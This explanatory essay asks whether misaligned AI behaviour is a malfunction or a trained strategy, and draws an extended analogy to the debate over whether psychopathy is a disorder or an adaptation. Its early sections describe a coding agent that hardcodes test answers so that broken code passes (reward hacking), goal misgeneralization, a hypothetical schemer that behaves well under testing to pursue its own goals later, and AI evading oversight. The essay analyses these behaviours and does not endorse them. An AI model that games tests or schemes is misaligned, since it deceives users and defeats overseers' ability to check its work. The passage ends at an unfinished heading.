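# Is misaligned AI behavior a malfunction or a well-functioning strategy?

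## What separates a malfunction from a strategy?

Misalignment is behavior, or a motive, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system that departs from what its developers or users intended. It ranges from a chatbot giving bad directions to a system hiding its actions from the people running it. The term does not specify the cause. Something in the system may have failed, or everything in it may have worked, but toward an end its makers did not have in mind. Psychiatrists and evolutionary biologists have long debated the same two explanations for troubling human conduct, with psychopathy as a well-known test case, and philosophers have developed much of the vocabulary for this debate.

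Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a program, and supplies automatic tests that a correct program would pass. The agent doesn't find the fault. It edits the program to recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers, so every test passes but the program is still broken. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with expert advisers from more than thirty countries, calls this kind of behavior reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well in training or evaluation without fulfilling the intended goal. The user will say the agent malfunctioned, but someone who knows that its developers trained it on tasks graded by such tests may say it did what training had made it do.

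### How training shapes behavior

Both answers are reasonable because of how developers make these systems. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. When the model receives an input, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations are computed anew for every input. Researchers who study what happens inside a model spend much of their time on its activations.

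Training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and often images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the material badly. Over weeks or months, the model absorbs a broad range of information, along with a good deal of human bad behavior. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cheating and deception among the patterns a model is exposed to at this stage.

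Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score sometimes comes from human preferences, but for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, developers often use an automatic grader, such as a set of tests. The algorithm uses only the score, so if faking a passing test earns as much reward as repairing the program, it reinforces both, whether or not the model has any concept of reward.

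### Selected and intended functions

The coding agent's case separates two senses of "function". The selected function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection or, in a trained system, training kept it. Animals have kidneys today because ancestral kidneys filtered waste from the blood, so filtering waste is a function of kidneys. Hearts make a thumping noise, but that is not their function, because no animal has a heart on account of the noise. Selected function depends on a trait's history and has little to do with how often the trait produces the effect. In *Reconceptualizing Delusion*, Palafox-Harris and Sullivan-Bissett (2025) borrow the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though hardly any of them do.

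The intended function of a thing is what its designer wanted it to do. A kettle has only an intended function, but a trained model also has a function that comes from selection, because training kept whatever behavior scored well.

A malfunction is a mechanism's failure to perform its function, so the word has no definite meaning until someone names the function. The coding agent fails its intended function, which was to deliver a repaired program. But if training selected it for its test scores, it performs its selected function, which is to get tests to pass. Suppose instead that the developers caught and penalized every faked pass during training, and the agent still fakes one run in a thousand. Then it fails by both standards, and "malfunction" is the right word without qualification. The faked pass looks the same in both cases, and the user cannot see the training history that distinguishes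 them.

### Harmful dysfunction

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of mental illness, proposed that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. *What are Mental Disorders?* divides this account into a value component and a factual one. The value component is that the condition does harm, as judged by social norms. The factual component is that it stems from a dysfunction, meaning that some internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. Both are required, so grief is not a disorder, and neither is a failed mechanism that harms nobody. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* applies this test to psychopathy, where the harm is clear but the dysfunction is disputed.

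The same division is useful for AI. A faked test result does harm, which satisfies the value half of Wakefield's definition. The harm doesn't establish the factual half, that something in the model is broken, though people who discover a faked result are inclined to think it does.

The factual half is hard to settle. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* points out that *DSM-5*, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, relies on the word "dysfunction" without explaining it. The paper also goes through several rival models of mental function distinguished by the philosopher Thomas Schramme. Wakefield's model defines function by evolutionary history, and Schramme objects that a process which suited past environments may not suit the present one. Cognitive psychologists often treat a function as only a relation between inputs and outputs, which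 gives no standard for how the thing ought to work and so no way to call it broken. The philosopher Christopher Boorse ties function to the goals of survival and reproduction. A trait can be functional under one of these models and dysfunctional under another. Wakefield has defended his model against the critics in the book *Defining Mental Disorder*, and it remains the usual starting point.

### Madness as dysfunction and as strategy

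One of the critics in that volume is Justin Garson, a philosopher at Hunter College. In *Précis of Madness* (2025), Garson accepts Wakefield's definition of "mental disorder" in rough terms, but he suspects that many of the conditions now called disorders are functional. If they are, he thinks people should stop calling them disorders.

In *Madness: A Philosophical Exploration* (2022), Garson interprets the history of psychiatry as a contest between two outlooks. According to madness-as-dysfunction, a person is mad because something in the mind or brain is not working as it should. According to madness-as-strategy, everything is working as it should, and the madness serves some purpose. In *Madness-as-strategy as an alternative to psychiatry's dysfunction-centered model*, Garson (2024) argues that this contrast is different from the one between biology and psychology. For example, a therapist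 who explains panic by a self-perpetuating pattern of thoughts holds a dysfunction theory that involves no brain defect. Around 1800, the French physician Philippe Pinel took a strategy view of certain psychotic episodes, comparing them to fever, a bodily process with a healing purpose that a doctor should usually let run its course.

The choice of outlook changes what a clinician does. A drug is the natural response if depression is a chemical imbalance, but if it is an evolved signal that something in a person's life is going badly, the clinician should look for what is wrong in that life. Garson does not think one outlook fits every case. He considers the confusion of Lewy body dementia, in which misfolded proteins build up in the brain, a plain dysfunction, and allows that depression is sometimes a signal and sometimes the result of a tumor.

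Several readers have objected that the two outlooks do not exclude each other. Bortolotti, in a review of *Madness*, calls them "two sides of the same coin" because madness can serve an important end and still serve it poorly. Tekin (2023), in another review of *Madness*, notes that Garson never specifies what the strategy is for. Palafox-Harris and Sullivan-Bissett develop the objection in detail using delusions. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. On one leading theory, damage has cut the link between recognizing a face and feeling anything about it, and the delusion explains the missing feeling. That makes the delusion a strategy of a kind, they say, but one that rests on ordinary lapses of reasoning, since "I am ill" would be a better explanation. They do not think it easily follows that evolution designed the response. They find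 it more telling to ask whether the lapses are abnormal or the kind everyone commits.

Garson answered his critics in *Madness Revisited* (2025). He has no objection to mixed accounts, and he defends one on which a faulty signal in the brain sets off a delusion that then keeps the person able to function. He adds that minds may contain mechanisms "designed to fail". Freud thought that forgetting a former lover's name could be a way of managing grief, in which case memory breaks down on purpose. To the complaint about bad reasoning he replies that working as designed is not the same as working ideally. A newly hatched gosling imprints on the first large moving object it sees, normally its mother. If a porcupine happens to walk past, the gosling imprints on the porcupine. The outcome is dreadful for the gosling, and the mechanism has done precisely what selection shaped it to do. (The example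 is Wakefield's own.)

The gosling example shows that a sound mechanism can produce a bad result. It does not show that delusions are such a case, and Garson concedes that the step from "this benefits the person" to "evolution shaped it for that benefit" is open to dispute. For both delusions and AI behavior, the more precise question is which mechanism is involved and what its function is. In Capgras delusion, the emotional response to faces may be broken while the reasoning that interprets it works properly. An AI agent can likewise misread an error message, which is a simple fault, and then act very competently on the misreading. Researchers studying AI have an advantage over those studying evolution, because developers can keep a record of what training rewarded and no such record exists for the human mind.

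### Strategies with and without a plan

A strategy can be selected or planned. Bortolotti remarks that when madness is a strategy, it is rarely the mad person's own. It belongs to a god, the unconscious, or natural selection, which has no plans. A cuckoo chick, still blind, heaves its host's eggs out of the nest. This is a selected strategy because the behavior spread by benefiting the cuckoos that did it, and nobody supposes that the chick has thought about it. A planned strategy is behavior that an agent chooses because it expects the behavior to serve a goal. Garson discusses human cases in his reply to Sofia Jeppsson and Paul Lodge, who write from their own experience of madness and ask why a mad person could not deliberately adopt strategies for living with it. The schemer, the kind of AI system that worries safety researchers most, would also have a planned strategy. It would behave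 well in training and testing to gain influence for a later goal of its own.

There are four ways to explain unwanted AI behavior, and any of them could apply to the coding agent.

| Possibility | Where the behavior comes from | The coding agent on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown or noise | A mechanism fails, or chance tips the output | The agent loses track during a long session and overwrites the tests by mistake |
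| By-product | The behavior accompanied something that earned reward, and earned nothing itself | The agent has a habit of editing tests alongside code, which it picked up from human programmers |
| Selected strategy | The behavior scored well, so training strengthened it | Faked passes earned reward, and the agent now produces them without reasoning about graders |
| Planned strategy | The agent expects the behavior to serve a goal | The agent works out that the user will look only at the test results, and fakes them |

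All four can be malfunctions relative to the intended function, but only a breakdown is a malfunction relative to the selected one. The categories can overlap in a single system, because training may strengthen a general habit of planning, and the system can then use planning to find a trick that never came up in training. Consistent behavior doesn't prove strategy, because although noise varies from one attempt to the next, a broken part can fail the same way every time.

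### Lack of ability and the wrong goal

An experiment from the early 2020s shows that an agent can act competently and still get a bad result. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small game-playing agent, far simpler than today's language models, to collect a coin that was at the far right of every training level. As Bengio and colleagues retell it, when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and skillfully made its way to the old location, because it had learned to run right.

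If the agent had fallen into the first pit, it would have lacked ability, and more practice would have helped. But more practice on the same levels would not have changed what it did here, because running right kept earning full reward. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. They distinguish it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the model is an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment on misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The coding agent is also a case of misspecification, because its grader rewarded fakes. In the coin game, the grader was sound but the training levels were too similar. A developer would therefore fix the coding agent's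 grader and vary the coin game's levels.

The coin game also exposes a weakness in the idea of a selected function. In the training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so it is unclear whether training kept the agent's behavior because it led to the coin or because it led to that end. If the function was to run right, the agent still succeeds when the coin is moved. If it was to reach the coin, the agent fails, but even a sound mechanism may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The reward depended on the coin, which favors reaching the coin as the function, but the agent's behavior after the coin was moved fits running right. Researchers who want to know what such a system has learned must test it where the candidate goals lead to different actions.

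### "Malfunction" in official usage

Policy documents blur most of these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their February 2026 edition still lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside invented facts and faulty code. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Invented facts and faulty code are problems of reliability, which they define as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, and many of their examples result from a lack of skill. To escape control, by contrast, a system would need a great deal of skill, including the ability to carry out long plans and evade oversight, as well as a propensity to use that skill against people's intentions.

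The heading is defensible if "malfunction" means failure to perform the intended function, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that a part is broken. "Misaligned" is used just as broadly in the same work, where it covers an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him. The chatbot counts as misaligned there because it produced outputs no one intended, which is compatible with all four possibilities in the table.

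Other documents draw finer distinctions. CSIS separates ordinary errors, such as invented facts, from strategic misalignment, in which a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances an objective, and from lasting hostile objectives, which it says no study has shown in deployed models. Its middle category still includes both selected and planned strategies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the engineering distinction between validation and verification. It groups validation with defining a system's purpose and puts verification, the check that a system works as specified, under a separate heading. If the tests are the specification, the coding agent's program passes verification, and the fault lies in what the tests left out.

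## Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines deceit, indifference to other people's suffering, and reckless, often criminal conduct. Most psychiatrists and psychologists regard it as a mental disorder. A minority, mainly evolutionary psychologists and philosophers of biology, think it may be an adaptation, a way of exploiting others that natural selection has preserved because it aids reproduction as long as few people practice it. Both camps mostly accept Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, but they disagree about whether psychopathy involves a dysfunction.

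Whether psychopathy is a disorder matters in court. Jurjako points out in *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* that defendants whom experts classify as psychopaths tend to get harsher sentences, whereas a mental disorder would probably be a reason for leniency.

### Measuring psychopathy

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who lied freely, showed no remorse and had only shallow emotions. He thought he had to assume that they had "a genuine and very serious disability". The psychologist Robert Hare included many of Cleckley's criteria in the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the standard tool for assessing psychopathy in prisons and forensic hospitals. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case file, and scores each of twenty traits 0, 1 or 2. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30 out of 40 in North America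 and 25 in Europe.

Eighteen of the twenty traits fall into two groups, called factors. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits, such as glib charm, lying, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and antisocial behavior, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record. The other two traits, promiscuity and many short marriages, count toward the total score but belong to neither factor.

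The clinical threshold for psychopathy is a convention. *Is it good to be bad?*, a 2022 review of the evolutionary evidence by Ene, Wong and Salali, describes psychopathic traits as a continuum that includes everyone. Researchers measure these traits in the general population with questionnaires. The review reports that an estimated 1 to 3 percent of the population and 20 to 30 percent of prisoners meet the threshold, and that men who meet it outnumber women by at least two to one. Psychopathy overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis in *DSM-5*, but that diagnosis depends mostly on a history of bad conduct. Many people who qualify for it lack the coldness and charm of Factor 1.

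### The argument for adaptation

In 1987 Henry Harpending and Joan Sobus used game theory to argue that natural selection could favor people who take from others and give nothing back, and they proposed psychopaths as the human example. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey developed this idea into the account that most later writers discuss. Jurjako has defended a version of it against philosophers who consider psychopathy a disorder on any reasonable definition.

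Natural selection can act on a trait only if people differ in it partly for genetic reasons. Twin studies attribute roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variation in psychopathic traits to genes. That figure describes differences across a population, not the share of any one person's character that is genetic. The traits must also affect how many descendants a person leaves. Charm, callousness and a taste for short affairs could plausibly do so, especially for a man who leaves other people to raise his children.

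The next premise explains why such people are rare. Humans depend heavily on cooperation, and a cheat can do very well among trusting cooperators. As cheats multiply, they meet one another more often and their victims become warier, so cheating works less well. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a trait does better the rarer it is. Bluegill sunfish are a textbook example. Large males put energy into growth and parental care, while small "sneaker" males dart in to mate and leave. Sneaking works only while there are enough parental males to exploit.

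If selection has kept psychopathic traits in this way, the mechanisms behind them are doing what selection shaped them to do. They are not dysfunctional, so psychopathy is not a disorder by Wakefield's definition. In a passage that Jurjako quotes, Wakefield considers it unlikely that classic psychopathy is an adaptation, but says that if it were, psychiatrists should reclassify it as normal, though troublesome, variation.

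Mealey distinguished two routes to the same behavior. In her account, primary psychopathy comes from inherited traits that frequency-dependent selection keeps in the population, and it appears largely regardless of upbringing. Secondary psychopathy is a conditional response that develops in people whose circumstances make them unlikely to succeed by competing honestly.

### The hawk-dove model

A simple game shows how selection can hold a minority at a stable size. Two animals compete for a prize worth V in reproductive success. A hawk always fights, while a dove never does. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one wins V and the other is injured and loses C, so each averages (V − C)/2.

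Suppose that hawks make up a share p of a large population whose members meet at random. The average payoffs are then:

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the doves' average payoff from the hawks' gives (V − pC)/2. Hawks do better than doves when p is below V/C, worse when it is above, and equally well when it equals V/C. If the value of the prize, V, is greater than the harm from an injury, C, hawks take over completely. With V = 2 and C = 100, hawks and doves do equally well when hawks make up 2 percent of the population.

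| Share of hawks | Average hawk payoff | Average dove payoff | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.49 | 0.99 | Hawks increase |
| 2 percent | 0.98 | 0.98 | No change |
| 3 percent | 0.47 | 0.97 | Hawks decrease |

If every animal also gets 10 units of reproductive success from other parts of its life, and offspring behave like their parents, then in one generation a 1 percent share of hawks grows to about 1.05 percent, while a 3 percent share shrinks to about 2.87 percent.

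These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured V or C for human exploitation. Setting C at 10 would have put the balance at 20 percent. In 1997 Andrew Colman and Clare Wilson applied a hawk-dove model to antisocial personality and estimated that the strategy could persist only at a frequency below about 2 percent. Jurjako compares that figure with surveys that put psychopaths at around 1 percent of the population. The agreement is encouraging, but it's weak support, because this kind of model can produce almost any share, depending on the values chosen.

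The model also doesn't establish that hawks are a separate type of individual. The payoffs are the same whether 2 percent of individuals always fight or every individual fights in 2 percent of its encounters. Ene and colleagues argue that natural selection seems to have made humans flexible rather than dividing them into fixed types. They add that the good examples of cheating types come from insects and fish, and that biologists have little evidence of them in highly social species. Psychopathic traits also vary continuously, which is a problem for a theory of two types but doesn't refute it, since frequency-dependent selection can also maintain a continuous trait that many genes influence.

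Other theorists use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In these theorists' account, cheats stay rare because others detect them and retaliate. In experiments with students and prisoners, psychopathic people betray their partners more often. That fits the theory, but in a single round betrayal earns more whatever the partner does, so the result shows that psychopathic people are willing to exploit others and is only weak evidence that they are skilled at it.

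### Can such a costly life be an adaptation?

Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, objected that many psychopaths "do spectacularly badly in life". Jurjako cites an estimate that about 93 percent of adult male psychopaths in the United States are in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation. He replies that natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, which a criminal record does not necessarily prevent.

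The philosopher Dominic Murphy strengthened the objection by arguing that if large modern societies catch psychopaths so easily, the small groups in which humans evolved should have caught them even sooner. According to a well-known anecdote, some Inuit communities had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, steals, avoids hunting and takes sexual advantage of women while the other men are away. When asked what happened to such men, an informant said that somebody would invite them hunting and push them off the ice. Jurjako points out that, by this description, the *kunlangeta* had a good deal of success before anyone pushed him off the ice.

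The anecdote fits either view, because it leaves out how many children the man had and how they fared after his death. Ene and colleagues expect exploitation to have worked poorly in small-scale societies, because hunter-gatherers share food and childcare through dense networks, reputations spread quickly, and people shun those who don't cooperate. But they know of no study that has measured psychopathy in such a society. This is a serious gap, since humans lived in similar conditions for most of their evolution.

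Murphy also argued that impulsivity and poor planning look like defects in thinking rather than parts of a strategy. Jurjako answers with life history theory, the biological study of how organisms divide limited time and energy among growth, survival and reproduction. Where life is short and the future uncertain, an organism may leave more descendants by breeding early and taking what it can get, even if this shortens its life. Jurjako notes that testosterone may make adolescent males more reckless and so more likely to die, yet no one calls ordinary testosterone levels a disease.

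That reply shows that a trait with drawbacks can be functional, but not that psychopathy is. Ene and colleagues report criticism of how psychologists use life history theory. Biologists in the field build and test mathematical models, whereas psychologists have often relied on intuition about which traits go with a "fast" life and have gathered most of their data in Western, educated populations.

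### What the two views predict

The two accounts lead to different expectations about people who score high on psychopathy.

| Evidence | If psychopathy is a disorder | If psychopathy is an adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of disturbed early development | More common than in other people | No more common |
| Other mental illness | Often present too | Not especially likely |
| Reproductive success | Lower | About equal or higher, at least in ancestral conditions |
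| Mental abilities | Impaired, possibly across the board | Intact where exploitation requires them |
| Violence against relatives | More likely | No more likely, perhaps less |

A result that fits one column makes that explanation more likely but doesn't settle the question. A dysfunction can be narrow and leave most abilities untouched, and an adaptation can work badly in modern surroundings.

### Handedness as a test

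One way to investigate whether psychopathy is a disorder is to look at handedness. About one person in ten is left-handed. Left-handedness is somewhat more common after birth complications, low birth weight and stress during pregnancy, and it is also more common in people with schizophrenia. Psychologists therefore use it as a rough sign that something disturbed the brain's early development.

In *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021), Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues pooled every study they could find that recorded both handedness and psychopathy, which gave them 16 separate comparisons covering 1,818 people. They counted anyone left-handed, mixed-handed or ambidextrous as not right-handed. They reported results as Cohen's d, the difference between groups in standard deviations. A positive value means psychopathic people were less often right-handed. For comparison, an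 earlier pooled analysis found a handedness difference of d = 0.24 between schizophrenia patients and healthy people.

Seven comparisons of high and low scorers in the community, covering 757 people, gave d = 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.32). One large study dominated that figure, and when the researchers reduced its weight, the result fell to 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26). Six comparisons of psychopathic with other offenders, covering 966 people, gave 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23). Three small comparisons among psychiatric patients, covering 95 people, gave −0.10 (−0.80 to 0.61). None of these differences is statistically significant.

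Pullman and colleagues conclude that the disorder view received no support, but their data don't justify so strong a conclusion. Both intervals for the community samples include 0.24, the figure for schizophrenia, so psychopathy could be just as strongly related to handedness. Among the offenders, they found no difference in handedness between psychopaths and others. They had predicted this result if psychopathy is a disorder, because prisons hold many people with other mental illnesses. If it is an adaptation, they had predicted that the psychopaths would be right-handed more often. They acknowledge that how to interpret this comparison depends on who else was in the samples, which few of the original studies recorded.

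Even a precise null result would be limited evidence against a disorder, because handedness is such a weak marker of one. Chance events in development explain most of the variation in handedness. Schizophrenia raises the odds of not being right-handed by a factor of about 1.5, which would increase a rate of 10.6 percent to between 15 and 16 percent, so most people with schizophrenia are still right-handed. A disorder could easily arise without affecting handedness.

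In 2001 Martin Lalumière and colleagues found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer birth complications and more symmetrical bodies than other offenders. On symmetry, the psychopathic offenders did not differ from people who had committed no crimes. Each of these signs is weak evidence of normal development, but together they are stronger. But Pullman and colleagues found no study that made the most useful comparison, between psychopathic people with no other illness and people with a major mental illness.

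### Victims, abilities and other illnesses

If psychopathy is an adaptation, psychopaths should spare their relatives, who carry many of the same genes, whereas serious mental illness tends to raise the risk of violence within the family. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2012) tested this prediction using the files of 289 violent men assessed by a Canadian psychiatric hospital. The higher a man's psychopathy score, the less likely his victim was to be a blood relative.

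The pattern held when the researchers excluded sexual assaults, which people might avoid committing against relatives for separate reasons. It weakened when they excluded 49 men who had lived with family (p = 0.065, just short of the usual standard for significance), and psychopathic men were less likely to have lived with family. Only 41 of the 289 cases involved a relative. Crime type could also explain part of the result, because psychopathic offenders commit more crimes for gain, such as robbery, and robbers seldom target their parents. The finding is evidence against psychopathy being a general derangement, but little evidence against a narrower defect, for example in empathy, that leaves the ability to recognize kin intact.

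The evidence on abilities is also mixed. Krupp and colleagues list several that seem intact: psychopathic people can work out what others believe, and some studies find them unusually good at judging who would make an easy victim. They also list poorer performance on tests of emotional intelligence and on reasoning about social exchanges. Many studies also find that psychopathic people respond weakly to signs of fear and distress, as one would expect from Factor 1.

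Researchers disagree about what causes the weak response. James Blair and colleagues trace it to abnormal processing of emotion, centered on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from threats. Joseph Newman and colleagues attribute it to attention. In their experiments, psychopathic prisoners reacted almost normally to threatening cues when the task directed their attention to the cues, and in one study their amygdalas also responded normally. Jurjako takes this as a sign that the capacity is intact but switches on under different conditions. A critic could answer that noticing other people's fear without instructions is part of the function, so failing to notice it is the dysfunction. The experiments cannot settle this, because Jurjako and the critic disagree about what the mechanism evolved to do.

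Researchers who favor adaptation have also argued that psychopathy seldom accompanies other mental illness. Critics dispute this, and Krupp, Sewall and colleagues answer them at length in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013). In the studies that Ene and colleagues gathered, the results differ between the two factors. Male prisoners who scored high on Factor 1 were less anxious than others, and emotional coldness seems to protect somewhat against post-traumatic stress. Factor 2 is associated with worse mental and physical health.

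### Children and grandchildren

Reproductive success is the most direct test, and adaptationists often cite it. People with schizophrenia or autism tend to have fewer children, whereas psychopathic offenders appear to have at least as many as other offenders. Psychopathic people also start having sex earlier and have more partners. Some of this evidence is circular, however, because promiscuity and short marriages themselves raise a person's score on the PCL-R.

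Having more sexual partners does not necessarily mean having more children. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023), a review broadly sympathetic to evolutionary explanations, finds it unclear whether psychopaths leave more descendants. Contraception has weakened the link between sex and reproduction, and neglectful parenting may offset some of the reproductive gain from having more partners.

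Studies of whether people with more psychopathic traits have more children have produced mixed results. Ene and colleagues summarize a study of male convicts in which men with more of the interpersonal traits, such as charm and deceit, had more children, but men with more of the emotional and lifestyle traits had fewer. Emotional coldness was associated with having more children only among men whose parents had abused alcohol or drugs. In a community sample, both men and women with higher psychopathy scores had fewer children over their lives, after adjustment for age. A study of people past the age of having children found that all the psychopathic traits it measured were associated with larger families. Another study of older people found that those with more interpersonal traits had more children but fewer grandchildren.

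If that last result holds up, it counts against the adaptation view, because selection works through lasting lines of descent. But the result comes from one study of one population, which is not enough to establish it. Many of the other studies have a different weakness, because they sampled students or young adults who had not finished having children or had not started.

A strategy that frequency-dependent selection has kept stable should yield about as many descendants as its rivals, just as hawks and doves do equally well at the balance point of the hawk-dove model. An excess of children would suggest that psychopathy is currently spreading, though the theory is often misread on this point. Present-day family sizes are also limited as direct evidence of past selection, because a trait can raise reproduction now without having evolved to do so, and a trait that did evolve to do so may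 no longer work. Jurjako grants that the inference from current success to past selection is open to revision.

### Other reasons a harmful trait can persist

Harmful heritable traits can persist at low frequency without providing any benefit. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. If a trait depends on a very large number of genes, mutations in any of them can disrupt it, so some people may continue to be affected indefinitely. Geneticists call this explanation mutation-selection balance or mutation load. If it applied to psychopathy, the condition would be rare and partly inherited, as on the adaptation view, but affected people should have fewer children and more signs of disturbed development. The developmental markers collected so far do not support this explanation, but the mixed fertility studies leave it open. If psychopathic traits had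 almost no effect on reproduction, their frequency could also drift by chance.

Psychopathy could instead be a by-product of variation in useful traits. Some boldness and coolness under pressure are useful, but a population that varies in them will include a few people with far too much. Pullman and colleagues favor adaptation, but they think extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional. They compare it with bone, which is an adaptation even though a bone can be too dense. Their adaptation claim concerns the average case, but the usual PCL-R threshold selects people at the extreme end of the range, where their reasoning makes dysfunction most likely.

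Childhood adversity is consistent with psychopathy being either a disorder or an adaptation. Long-term studies have linked adult psychopathy to poor neighborhoods, parents with criminal records and very young mothers. Genes and upbringing interact. In a study of 561 adoptive families, toddlers were colder and less remorseful if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behavior, even though the toddlers had no contact with those mothers, and warm encouragement from the adoptive mother reduced the effect. A harsh childhood may damage a child's emotional development. It may also be a cue that life will be dangerous, to which the child's stress system adapts by making the person hard to frighten or shame. Marco Del Giudice and colleagues have developed the second idea into a theory called the adaptive calibration model.

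A correlation between adversity and psychopathy is consistent with psychopathy being either a disorder or an adaptation. Mealey's secondary route also requires evidence that the response is beneficial in the conditions that trigger it. The convicts from families with substance abuse offer only a faint hint of this. Pullman and colleagues are skeptical of the secondary route, noting that bad homes predict misconduct in young people generally, but those who are already callous and unemotional misbehave whatever their homes are like.

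### Is there a psychopathic brain?

A consistent brain abnormality in psychopaths would seem to favor the disorder view, and for decades many researchers believed they had found one. The idea goes back to Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived severe damage to the front of his brain and, according to some accounts, became disrespectful and irresponsible. Later patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people weigh outcomes, showed some similar changes, but rarely the full set of psychopathic traits. Theories of psychopathy came to focus on that region, nearby areas and the amygdala.

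In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) compared the original research with how reviewers had described it. They found 38 MRI studies that compared brain structure with PCL-R scores. Of the 791 results these studies reported, 64 percent were null, meaning they showed no significant relationship. In 45 reviews of the same literature, only 9 percent of the 1,001 results mentioned were null.

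For the amygdala, the original studies reported six null results, four reductions in volume, one enlargement, one difference in shape and one nonlinear relationship. The reviews mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, but only three of those mentions were of null results. Reviewers left out most of the negative evidence, so readers who relied on reviews, including people who advise courts, would have thought the field far more consistent than it was.

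The newest systematic review, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), also covers brain activity. It includes 101 studies of three regions along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including the one that Gage's case made famous. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4 percent were null, and the significant results were scattered across the regions. A 2022 review by Deming and two co-authors had already concluded that amygdala findings were less consistent than researchers had thought.

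Pooled analyses of brain activity in psychopathy have produced opposite results. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 studies and found increased activity in the amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about oneself and others. A later analysis, *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, found decreased activity in both. Differences in the tasks and samples might explain the conflict, but a brain signature that changes direction between analyses can't be used for diagnosis.

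Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a co-author of the 2021 and 2024 reviews, writes in *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, an essay for Nautilus, that no reliable evidence connects psychopathy with brain abnormalities of any kind. But counting null results can understate real effects, because small studies often miss modest differences. Deming and colleagues found null results slightly less often in larger samples. If there were no real effects, about 5 percent of tests should be significant by chance, but they found nearly 15 percent. Small true effects or selective publication could explain the surplus. The counts do rule out a large, dependable abnormality that current MRI methods can detect in the regions that the main theories picked out.

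This weakens the disorder view's most popular evidence without refuting the view, because a mechanism can fail in ways that a scanner does not show. It also weakens some of the evidence for the adaptation view. Jurjako cites imaging studies in which psychopathic people showed unusual amygdala activity while they cooperated or cheated, and presents the difference as a design feature of an exploitative strategy, but those studies belong to the same unreliable literature. Even a reliable difference would not decide between the two views, because people who behave differently must differ somewhere in the brain, whether or not anything there is broken.

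### One label, possibly several conditions

Some of the conflicting results may come from treating psychopathy as one thing. In the handedness data, offenders who scored high on Factor 1 tended to be right-handed more often than others (d = −0.27), and those who scored high on Factor 2 less often (d = 0.16). Both results fall just short of significance, and the Factor 1 result reverses if an outlying study is included. These results would mean little alone, but studies of health and illness show a similar split, with most of the problems linked to Factor 2. Studies of family size also show this split, though less clearly.

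Pullman and colleagues suggest that the impulsive, chronically antisocial pattern and the cold, manipulative one may have separate origins. Many persistent offenders come from deprived homes and show signs of disturbed development, and only a small fraction meet the criteria for psychopathy. If the two patterns have different causes, one might involve a dysfunction and the other not, and a single psychopathy score out of 40 would not distinguish them. Jurjako also accepts that the label "psychopathy" covers a mixed group.

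Researchers agree that psychopathic traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, partly heritable and very harmful to other people, but they have not found a consistent brain abnormality. They also don't know whether selection ever favored the traits. Frequency-dependent selection could explain them, but no one has confirmed this in humans. Better evidence would require studies that report the two factors separately, exclude people with other mental illnesses, and follow families through to the grandchildren, including in small-scale societies.

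## Which motives does AI training select for?

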